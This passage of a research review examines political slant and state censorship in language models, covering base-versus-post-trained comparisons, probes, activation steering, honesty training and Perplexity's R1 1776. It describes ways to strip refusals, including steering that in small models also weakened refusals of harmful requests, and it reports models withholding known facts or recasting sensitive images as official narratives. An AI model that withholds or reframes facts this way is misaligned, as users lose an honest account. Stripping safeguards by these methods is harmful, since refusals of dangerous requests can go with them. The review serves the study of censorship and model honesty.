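The flyer results are harder to interpret because the request began "There is a protest in" the country concerned, so a model could reasonably have assumed that the user was there and in danger. The Oversight Board concludes that demonstrators in Brisbane, Australia, might get less help with a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia, but it never asked for a flyer for a protest in Brisbane. The researchers' address was in Australia, but the request did not mention this. The limerick request is a fairer test because it did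 not mention a protest.

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by making small changes to the request. If a model refused to write a flyer against the Thai king for use in Bangkok but wrote one for Brisbane, it would be responding to the danger to the user. If it refused both, it would be applying Thailand's restrictions abroad. They could also invent a kingdom and vary whether the request mentioned a law against insulting its king. The model would have no training text about the country, so any change in its refusals would come from the mention of the law.

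The developers have not offered an explanation. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Associated Press emailed several AI companies about the study and received no immediate replies. A month later, Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In *An Export We Don’t Want*, Oversight Board member Suzor writes that inadequate checks by the companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship. The Board wants AI companies to publish the government requests they receive about their models' output, as some social media companies already do for posts. Such records could show whether a government had asked for a restriction, which researchers can't learn from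 a model's answers.

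## Comparing models before and after post-training

When a developer releases both a base model and its post-trained version, researchers can ask both the same political questions. If the base model already has a slant, post-training can't be its only source. A slant that appears only after post-training is harder to interpret, because post-training may have created it or brought out something the base model had learned but didn't show. Researchers who have made this comparison disagree about which stage matters more, and most have studied American or European party politics rather than the positions of governments.

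### How researchers question a base model

Because a base model only continues text, researchers write the prompt so that an answer is the most likely continuation. For example, in *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) add "Response:" after the question, then collect several continuations and use a judge model to label the position each one takes.

Researchers can also read the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer, without letting it write anything. Bladon did this with questions about conflicts between two countries, labelled A and B. The score is the log-odds,

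log P(A) − log P(B).

A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means the model favours A by about 2.7 to 1, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

Base models often favour an answer because of its position. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 80% and option B 20%, whichever country is listed as A. The log-odds in favour of China are +1.39 when China is A and −1.39 when it is B, so the average is 0. A researcher who tested only one order would mistake this positional preference for a political one.

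The method also requires the model to give the letters A and B a substantial combined probability. The base version of Mistral 7B gave them only 0.04%, so its score compares two tiny numbers and means little.

### Base models near the political centre

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models had to answer "Support" or "Oppose" to questions on subjects such as abortion, gun control and healthcare, taken from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American voters. Each model answered every question ten times, with the two options reversed in half the runs, and the researchers kept its most common answer.

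They then used principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which the voters' answers varied most, which ran from Democratic to Republican, and placed the models on that scale. On the 2022 questions, the average voter who identified as a strong Democrat scored −3.06 and the average strong Republican about +4.2.

Post-training moved all three models to the left. On the 2022 questions, Qwen moved by 3.4 points, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0, and all three ended near −2.75, close to the strong Democrats. The base versions of Qwen and Falcon had been within about a point of voters who favour neither party. Llama's base version was already at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats, so most of its final leaning was there before post-training, although its base version was closer to the centre on the 2024 questions.

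The three base models scored near the centre because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, not because their answers were moderate. Reversing the options rarely changed their answers, so they were not simply choosing whichever came first. (A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, did that, and the researchers dropped it.) But a model that tended to answer "Support" to everything would also pass the reversal check, and it would score near the centre if the questions were balanced.

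Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found the same pattern in older models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass test and the World Values Survey, an established international questionnaire, and worded each one in three ways. They asked about each wording in ten ways and let the models answer freely. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the base models scored around zero and the post-trained versions scored further left.

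Here too, results varied widely around the average. The base version of Llama 2 7B came out moderately left-wing when asked to "give your opinion" on the statements, but strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond" to them. Faulborn and colleagues report large statistical uncertainty for all the base models, because many of the models' answers were poor. Their result is therefore weak evidence that base models are neutral, but the shift to the left after post-training appeared with most ways of asking.

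The answers a test permits can also affect whether post-training appears to make a model more partisan or more neutral. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on politicians' social media posts and found that post-training raised the share of neutral responses from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Aldahoul and colleagues offered no neutral option, so a model that would normally avoid taking sides had to choose a side.

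### Stances already present in the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the public training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset.

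They also measured the stance of each dataset on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the stance is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*).

For example, 30 documents in favour and 10 against give a score of +0.5. The study measured the models' stances on the same issues using 239 statements from European websites that match voters to parties. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, across 72 combinations of wording and instructions.

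The stances of the training text and the models were closely correlated. For the Olmo 3 base model, the correlation with its main pretraining data was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect correlation. After the first stage of post-training, the model's correlation with the data for that stage was 0.96. Falcon 2's base model had a correlation of 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66, which could be due to chance. Each figure is based on only eight points, one per policy issue, so the uncertainty is large. The true correlation for the Olmo 3 base model could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.99.

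Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between text and model is already established in pretraining. This seems to contradict the finding that base models are near the centre, but both can be true of the same model. The figures below are invented:

| Policy | Training text | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More social welfare | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| More environmental protection | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
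| Tighter limits on migration | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Freer markets | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Both models correlate perfectly with the training text, because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, regardless of their size. On a left–right scale, however, the base model would be close to the centre, and post-training would appear to move it well to the left. In Ceron and colleagues' actual results, the Olmo 3 models leaned the same way on each issue at every stage, but the base model's stances were weaker.

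The correlations can't show which text a model learned its stances from. All the datasets leaned the same way on each issue, and the stances of the four pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. A model would therefore match a dataset it never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associative, not causal.

Their counts may also explain the shift to the left. Olmo 3's main pretraining data had 1.77 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The data for its first stage of post-training contained less political content overall, but had 6.28 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

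The choice of models could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Only Olmo 3 had public data for every stage, so Ceron and colleagues' comparison of stages depends on one model. Its base version had already been trained on some instructions, which other developers may save for post-training.

### Changing the post-training data on purpose

In an experiment, Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on two sets of instructions and responses. One was the English part of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The other was Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers that a language model had written. They tested the models on topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change throughout training.

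The instruction data largely determined the models' stances, and did so early in training. On immigration, the smaller Llama model's average probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, mostly in the first tenth of the run. After training on Alpaca, it rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the training sets, as about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Later training on standard pairs of better and worse answers changed the stances little, because the two answers in a pair usually took similar positions.

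Nobody compiled WildChat or Alpaca to teach politics, so a shift in a model's political positions after post-training is not evidence that the developer wanted it, let alone that a government did.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, in 11 mixtures ranging from all one party's to all the other's. The models exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. When most of the examples gave the Democrats' answer, for instance, the model gave it even more often than the examples did. The preference also spread, more weakly, to survey questions that the training had not covered. When the models reasoned before answering, they exaggerated the imbalance less.

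These experiments show that post-training can give a base model a political preference. They don't measure how much pretraining contributes, because the researchers did not vary the politics of the pretraining text.

### Crossing two base models with two sets of instructions

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the effects of pretraining and finetuning together in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, producing 12 models, to show how much the results vary by chance.

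The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. One is the framing effect, where a person prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". For each bias, they compared a model's responses to a neutral question and to a version designed to trigger the error. This gave each model 32 scores. They then checked whether these scores were more similar among models with the same base than among models trained on the same instructions.

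The models separated into groups better by base model than by instruction set. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no separation, they scored 0.104 when grouped by base and 0.028 when grouped by instruction set. Two of the biases had gone in opposite directions in the original OLMo and T5 models, and swapping the instruction sets mostly failed to reverse them.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. But 0.104 is still weak separation, so pretraining explains more of the pattern than the instructions do, though not most of it. The two base models also differ in size, architecture and training text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. A check on versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are more alike in design, gave the same pattern. The researchers used LoRA, which limits how much the instructions can change a model,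 but the Llama 2 and Mistral versions had gone through full training.

The result differs from Bhatia and colleagues' partly because the two teams measured different things. Instruction sets often contain answers on immigration or climate, but they rarely teach a model how to react to a misleading number. Post-training may therefore change a model's political stance more easily than its habits of judgment.

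Whether a model's preference persists when a question is reworded may also matter. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 at each stage of training to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, and then put the same choices into 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Strong preferences that persisted after rewording rose from 9.8% of questions in the base model to 12.6% in the final model, while those that disappeared rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. If political preferences follow the same pattern, a test with a single wording would exaggerate the effect of post-training.

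*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' internal activity instead of their answers. It found that models learn during pretraining to distinguish kinds of moral language, and that post-training selectively alters those distinctions. A base model whose answers look neutral may therefore already have learned many of the distinctions that a later slant relies on.

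### Base models and the Chinese government

These findings apply only partly to corpora shaped by governments. The American web has plenty of text from both parties, so a base model can learn both sides' positions and post-training can favour one of them. Where a government has deleted one side's account, the base model may have only the other to learn from, so its answers may be one-sided even before post-training. The survey scales don't help here, because they compare models with American voters and don't measure which facts an answer leaves out.

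Bladon made the comparison that is closest to the question of state influence. The test covered seven pairs of base and post-trained models and 28 pairs of countries. In a typical scenario, one country shoots down another's military aircraft after it enters its airspace, and the model chooses which of them acted more justifiably. Either country could be the aggressor, and Bladon also asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a real preference would reverse the answer. These are the scores for China from the Chinese companies' models, in English:

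| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen changed from no clear preference to favouring China by about 18 to 1. GLM and Baichuan moved the same way but ended near neutral, and Yi moved slightly against China. All three Western models also moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one might expect from their developer's country, but with so few models this could be chance.

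The Qwen result is good evidence that post-training can produce a slant towards China in a model whose base version doesn't show one. Bladon changed the wording of the question in three ways and found the same slant each time. With invented country names, post-trained Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong", so it was not just recalling facts about China. But the preference was much weaker when Qwen explained its reasoning before choosing. Its score fell to +0.84, and it picked China's side barely more often than the other.

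The scenarios also left out Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where official text and censorship are most concentrated. A base model could judge an airspace dispute evenly and still repeat the government's account of 1989. Bladon acknowledges that base models may have preferences the test doesn't reveal.

Bladon attributes geopolitical bias to post-training, but the results on language give some support to the corpus route. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. The average gap was 0.32 for the base models and 0.52 for the post-trained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the language gap seems to start in pretraining, though it is small, and two of the seven base models gave unreliable readings. The translations may also have contributed to the gap, because Claude translated the scenarios into Chinese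 in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, which could have led the models to continue as state media would.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 before and after post-training across many groups of topics. The difference was largest for politically sensitive topics about China, whereas in Llama 2 the difference on those topics was below average. This is consistent with a change introduced by Alibaba's post-training, but it doesn't show which way the answers changed or whether the company intended it.

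### When post-training data comes from another model

A slant that clearly first appears in post-training may still come from another developer's corpus, because developers often train a new model on text that an existing model wrote. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's output can pick up the other model's political preference even when that output contains no questions about opinions.

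*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) describes a case where this may have happened. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA. When asked in simplified Chinese characters whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91. The probability was 0.06 in traditional characters and 0.03 in English.

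The answer could have come from web text or from the output of Chinese companies' models, which NVIDIA lists among its post-training data. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that passages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. Testing the model before post-training would help separate the two explanations. If the difference between scripts appeared only after post-training, the Chinese models' output would be a more likely source, although NVIDIA would have had no political aim in using it.

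### The nearest evidence on Russia

*Friend or Foe?* measured how further training changed the answers of Google's Gemma on Russian disinformation, but the version of Gemma it started from may already have been post-trained. The effect varied by subject. When questioned in Russian about Russia's annexation of Crimea, Gemma and the three models that others had built from it all gave the same position a weight of 75%, so further training had not changed the answer in that case.

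When asked in Russian in one particular way, Gemma gave only 35% to the view that Ukrainians are a nation distinct from Russians. This slant was there before anyone adapted the model for Ukrainian or Russian users. It could have come from Russian web text or from Google's post-training, and only a test of the pretrained model could show which.

### A crossed experiment on state text

A political version of Itzhak and colleagues' experiment would need two base models of the same design, trained on text that differs only in how much of it a government has scripted or removed. Researchers would train both on two instruction sets, one of them written to follow official positions, and then score how favourable the answers are to the government. Suppose the average scores, out of 100, were these:

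| Pretraining text | Neutral instructions | Official-position instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Without scripted news | 30 | 50 |
| With scripted news | 40 | 60 |

Scripted news adds 10 points regardless of the instructions that follow, and the official-position instructions add 20 regardless of the earlier text. If the bottom-left score were 30 instead of 40, scripted news would raise the score only in models later trained on the official-position instructions. Testing the base models alone could miss that effect.

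Researchers have so far varied the pretraining text and the instruction training in separate studies. Waight and colleagues varied the Chinese text and gave every model the same English instruction training, which left the slant in place. Bhatia and colleagues varied the instructions, but their base models had no known differences in how much state text they had learned from.

Researchers would need to choose the instructions carefully, because even neutral ones can affect what a model retains from pretraining. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained models to show compassion for animals late in pretraining, then gave them different kinds of further training. The compassion weakened in models trained to be helpful but not in those trained to write code. A slant from state media might likewise fade in a general chatbot but persist in a model built for programming.

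The experiment would also need several random seeds, several wordings of each question and at least two languages. It should include questions about facts that the government suppresses, because a favourability score can't detect omissions. The main obstacle is cost. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different corpora but rejected it as too expensive, even for models much smaller than those most people use.

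## What censored open models still know

A model may refuse to answer a political question because its developer trained it to withhold the answer or because it never learned one. The refusal looks the same either way. The difference matters to anyone who wants to undo the censorship, because further training or a differently worded question can bring out a fact the model withholds but not one missing from its training corpus.

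Researchers can investigate what censored open models still know by running them without the developer's filters. They can also measure a model's internal activity, alter that activity while the model runs, or retrain it.

### Asking the question differently

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* measured how much two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, could report about censored subjects. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen protests, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. They kept the 100 questions that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

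To compile a list of correct facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and split the answers into short statements. They kept statements that appeared at least three times and that another model confirmed, for a total of more than 1,500. They then asked the Qwen models each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if more of the ten answers stated it correctly than contradicted it.

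Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking initially gave 26% of the facts. After training on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China, it gave 73%. The examples didn't contain the missing facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. To check whether examples written by Western models could have passed on some knowledge, the researchers had the censored models write the examples instead, and the training generally worked better.

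Two simpler methods also helped. In one, the researchers showed the model truthful answers to unrelated questions before asking their own. In the other, they presented the question as part of a document to continue, not as a chat message. Both methods also made much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, more accurate.

Some of these methods may work by disrupting the trained behaviour more than by encouraging honesty. Ordinary chat examples unrelated to truthfulness also improved the answers, as did training on Alpaca, the general instruction dataset that Bhatia and colleagues used. But when the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with DeepSeek's, the training made the model less honest.

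The censored models could also recognise many of their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the Qwen models judged whether it was true almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking a model whether its last answer contained anything inaccurate was less reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reported errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

No method removed every falsehood. The 73% also doesn't measure how much censored knowledge Chinese models retain in general. The researchers preferred questions that Qwen3-32B sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused, which skewed the test toward facts the models had learned. The list of facts came from an American model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the test couldn't detect knowledge of anything that model hadn't learned. The 27% of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking never gave may have been missing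 from its corpus, too obscure for a small model to retain, or learned but still withheld.

Other Chinese models have given facts in one setting that they withheld in another. Frank (2026) reports in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* that Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. DeepSeek-R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that a 70-billion-parameter version skipped this step in 96% of its refusals. When the researchers supplied the first words of the reasoning, the model could describe the Tiananmen protests in detail.

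A comparison of two DeepSeek models also suggests that later training causes many refusals. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to DeepSeek-R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. V3 censored only about 13% of them. Selecting prompts that R1 censors exaggerates the gap, and V3's uncensored answers may not be accurate. Even so, a lack of training text is a poor explanation for R1's refusals if a closely related model rarely refuses the same prompts.

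### What a probe can and cannot detect

Researchers can also look for signs of censorship in a model's internal activity. As a model processes a question, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to sort those lists into two groups. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and assigns the question to a group based on the total.

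Frank trained probes on 48 questions, half about subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive and half matching questions about other subjects. In all nine models he tested, the probes sorted every question correctly at every layer he examined. This result does not necessarily mean that the models contain a dedicated detector for political danger.

But probes that Frank trained to separate questions about food from questions about technology also scored 100%. So did probes trained on the political questions after he shuffled their labels at random, which left no systematic difference between the two groups.

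The probe can fit any labels for Frank's 48 questions, even meaningless ones, because Qwen3-8B represents each question with 4,096 numbers. If three points on a sheet of paper are not all in a line, and each is labeled A or B, a straight line can always separate the As from the Bs. With four points at the corners of a square, and the As at opposite corners, no straight line can do it. But if one corner is lifted off the paper, a flat sheet can pass between the two groups. In general, *n* points that don't line up in some special way can be split into any two groups once there are *n* − 1 dimensions. For 48 questions, 47 dimensions would be enough, far fewer than the 4,096 available.

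A better test is whether the probe can sort questions it was not trained on. Frank's sensitive questions covered six subjects: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, COVID-19, and Xi Jinping and the Party. He trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each subject in turn. In eight models, the probes' average accuracy was between 93.8% and 100%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50% on questions left out of training, no better than guessing.

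The models' representations of these subjects therefore have something in common, although the test was small. It included only one sensitive question each on Hong Kong and COVID-19. Frank also chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results, and the average across the middle and later layers was only 78.8% for GLM-4. The matching questions were not about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, so a probe may have learned to recognise questions about China in general. Comparing sensitive questions with harmless ones about Chinese food or railways would help rule this out.

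Even a reliable probe shows only that a model distinguishes a subject, not that the model censors it. Phi-4-mini, an American model from Microsoft, scored 99% on the left-out subjects. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model, also distinguished political questions but almost never refused them. Frank uses the word "routing" for what a model has learned to do once it detects a subject, and argues that this is what differs between companies. A probe also doesn't show whether a model has learned the facts, since a model could recognise a question about 1989 without being able to describe what happened.

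### Suppressing the signal for political sensitivity

Researchers can test whether an internal signal affects a model's answers by changing it while the model runs, a technique called activation steering. They compare the model's average activity on two kinds of question, treat the difference as the signal, and then strengthen or weaken it. If a censored model gives correct facts when researchers weaken the signal, it must have learned them already, because steering adds no text.

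Frank suppressed the signal for political sensitivity in four models. He reports that three of them, GLM-4-9B, a small DeepSeek-R1 model and Phi-4-mini, then gave mostly accurate answers, but the improvement was small because many of their answers had already been accurate. As a comparison, Frank also suppressed the signal linked to refusing harmful requests. The table gives the pooled results, with 32 answers in each column.

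| Type of answer | No change | Political signal suppressed | Safety signal suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| Partly accurate | 15.6% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| Evasive on China | 18.8% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Invented or empty | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.2% |

The rise from 46.9% to 53.1% is a difference of two answers. Suppressing the safety signal produced slightly more answers that were at least partly accurate, 25 compared with 24, so the gain wasn't specific to the political signal. And Phi-4-mini has no Chinese censorship to remove.

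The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but got the events wrong. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism. Of 96 answers, only one was accurate, while 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and 19% were garbled. Frank concludes that this model stores its knowledge of the events together with the signal that they are sensitive, so suppressing the signal damages the knowledge. But the 96 answers came from runs at several suppression strengths, and the strongest made the model's writing less coherent in general.

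The results also depended on which questions Frank used to find the signal. A signal derived only from questions about Tiananmen eliminated Qwen3-8B's refusals on that subject. A signal derived from questions on eight subjects reduced the model's refusal rate on a broader set of questions only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. Even a single model may not have one internal switch for political censorship.

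### Features tied to national narratives

A different method produced better answers from Qwen3-8B. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity of two models into recurring patterns called features. This version separates features the models share from those that appear in only one.

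Researchers found a feature in Qwen3-8B linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The unmodified model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made the model write propaganda, while weakening it led to a more truthful answer. They also found narrower features for official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to other countries.

Qwen3-8B had probably learned about Tiananmen, even though it invented events in Frank's experiment. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model of similar size from the same family, recovered most of the facts after honesty training. Frank's steering probably disrupted Qwen3-8B's access to the facts. An invented answer after steering is therefore weak evidence that the training corpus lacked them.

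Llama had a feature linked to American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is special among nations. Strengthening this feature turned a balanced answer into one that asserted American superiority. Weakening it had no clear effect, so the feature doesn't show that Llama normally promotes this view.

In both models, strengthening the feature produced the same national narrative even when the question was about another country. When Jiralerspong and Bricken transferred the feature to the other model, it had almost no effect. They found the Chinese feature in all five training runs of the crosscoder and the American one in four. But earlier research had led them to expect ideological features, and most features that seemed specific to one model had no meaningful effect on its behaviour.

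Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about how the features arose. A feature linked to Party positions could come from state text in the corpus or from examples that Alibaba wrote for post-training. They found a similar feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on the base version of Qwen3-8B, so the two findings are not independent. Comparing Qwen before and after post-training might show when the feature appeared, but in early tests their method worked poorly when comparing a model with its own post-trained version.

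### Side effects of removing refusals

Steering can damage a model's other abilities or weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tested for both in Qwen3-Next-80B. They used 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics, 100 harmful requests that any model should refuse, and several standard tests of ability. The table shows the results for the version of their method that worked best.

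| Test | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive political questions refused | 92.35% | 23.82% |
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 99% |
| School mathematics | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Programming | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| Following instructions | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Health questions | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Philosophy questions | 73.0% | 69.5% |
| Engineering questions | 76.9% | 67.7% |

Most abilities barely changed, but the engineering score fell by about nine points. Keeping the safety refusals was harder than the table suggests. With seven other versions of the method, the same model refused between 81% and 92% of harmful requests. In two smaller models, with 4 billion parameters each, these refusals fell from 99% to 55% and from 98% to 78%. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a small model represents all kinds of refusal in much the same way, so removing political refusals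 removes the others too.

The 92.35% is not comparable with Pan and Xu's refusal rates, because García-Ferrero and colleagues used a model judge that also counted answers that repeated the official narrative, changes of subject and omissions as refusals. They considered 30% to 40% a reasonable refusal rate after steering, since some of the questions could amount to incitement and a model might be right to decline them.

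They conclude that the model had substantial knowledge of the censored subjects, including several points of view. Their examples support this, but they did not check the steered answers for accuracy. The fall from 92.35% to 23.82% means that the judge accepted more answers as direct, and some of those could have been wrong. The honesty experiment is better evidence of retained knowledge because it compared the answers with a list of facts.

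Steering can also add censorship. When García-Ferrero and colleagues strengthened the refusal signal, Qwen refused nearly 50% of questions about world politics, up from 25%, with little effect on ordinary requests. Strengthening the signal further, which raised the figure to 72%, somewhat increased its refusals of ordinary requests. Anyone who runs an open model could therefore restrict political discussion without retraining the model.

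### R1 1776: retraining to remove censorship

In early 2025 the American AI company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to remove Chinese censorship. eWeek reports that the name was meant to symbolise freedom of information. Perplexity also had a practical reason to retrain the model. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* points out that a model that avoids the subject of Taiwan is less useful to someone who asks how a Chinese invasion would affect the share price of the chip designer Nvidia.

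Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained DeepSeek R1 on 40,000 prompts with factual answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. The company did not disclose where the answers came from. Its documentation for the retrained model, *R1 1776*, describes a test on over 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human reviewers and model judges looked for evasive or sanitised answers. It also reports that the retrained model did as well as the original on mathematics and reasoning tests.

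R1 1776 provides less evidence about what DeepSeek-R1 had already learned than the honesty experiment provides about Qwen. Perplexity supplied factual answers on censored topics, so a correct answer may have come from Perplexity. This may not matter to users, and it helps where the original corpus lacked the facts. But the model's account of those topics depends partly on sources that Perplexity chose and did not name, and a test for evasion would not reveal a slant in those sources.

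Rager and colleagues independently tested the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. Because a fixed list of questions can miss topics nobody thought to include, they had the model suggest topics it might refuse, tested each one, and used the results to find more. On another model, whose developers had published its safety training data, this method found about five sixths of the topics it was trained to refuse.

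A compressed version of R1 1776 still refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the full version did not refuse. Companies often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. Perplexity had checked the full model during development but was using the compressed one in its own service. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Rounding may explain why the refusals came back, although Rager and colleagues did not test this. Suppose retraining changes a parameter from 0.500 to 0.503. Rounded to two decimal places, both values are 0.50, so the change disappears. Whatever the mechanism, Perplexity's retraining had overridden the refusals without erasing them. Anyone who relies on such a model would need to test the exact version they run.

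### From refusals to official narratives

A model that stops refusing may give the official narrative instead. Frank tested this in three generations of Qwen with 16 pointed questions in Chinese about sensitive subjects. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (a neutral account) to 5 (one that repeated Party talking points and denied established facts). The average score excluded refusals.

| Model | Released | Refusals | Official-narrative score |
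|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The newest models' answers followed the official narrative most closely, but these models also refused least often, so counting only refusals would make them seem the least censored. On equivalent questions about Western history, such as the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio, the models' answers scored about 1, so they weren't defending governments in general.

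But the figures don't show a steady change from one form of censorship to the other. Refusals rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 before falling to zero, and two of the Qwen3.5-9B answers were short scripted statements that the judge considered close to refusals. Human reviewers had already classified 94% of the Chinese answers from the oldest model, Qwen2.5-7B, as propaganda, leaving little room for that share to rise. With 16 questions, each refusal changes the rate by more than six percentage points. Frank's separate comparison of refusal rates shows how unreliable small samples can be. The Chinese model Kimi K2 refused questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matching Western questions when he used eight of each, but 9 points more often when he used 32.

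Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer shift in a larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They asked models that accept both pictures and text to describe sensitive images, such as photographs of the Tiananmen protests, and to introduce people and events named only in text. The table shows the results for four generations of Qwen, with 2,412 responses from each.

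| Model | Refusals | Official-narrative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Most official-narrative answers replaced a sensitive subject with a harmless one. One described a column of tanks on a Beijing avenue as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the official-narrative answers.

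Some of the increase may come from general improvements in the models. A model can't give the official interpretation of a photograph it doesn't recognise, and newer models may recognise more photographs. The typical answer also grew from about 200 characters to about 800, which left more room for official phrases. Yang and colleagues note that the models differ in size, and that the newest has a different design.

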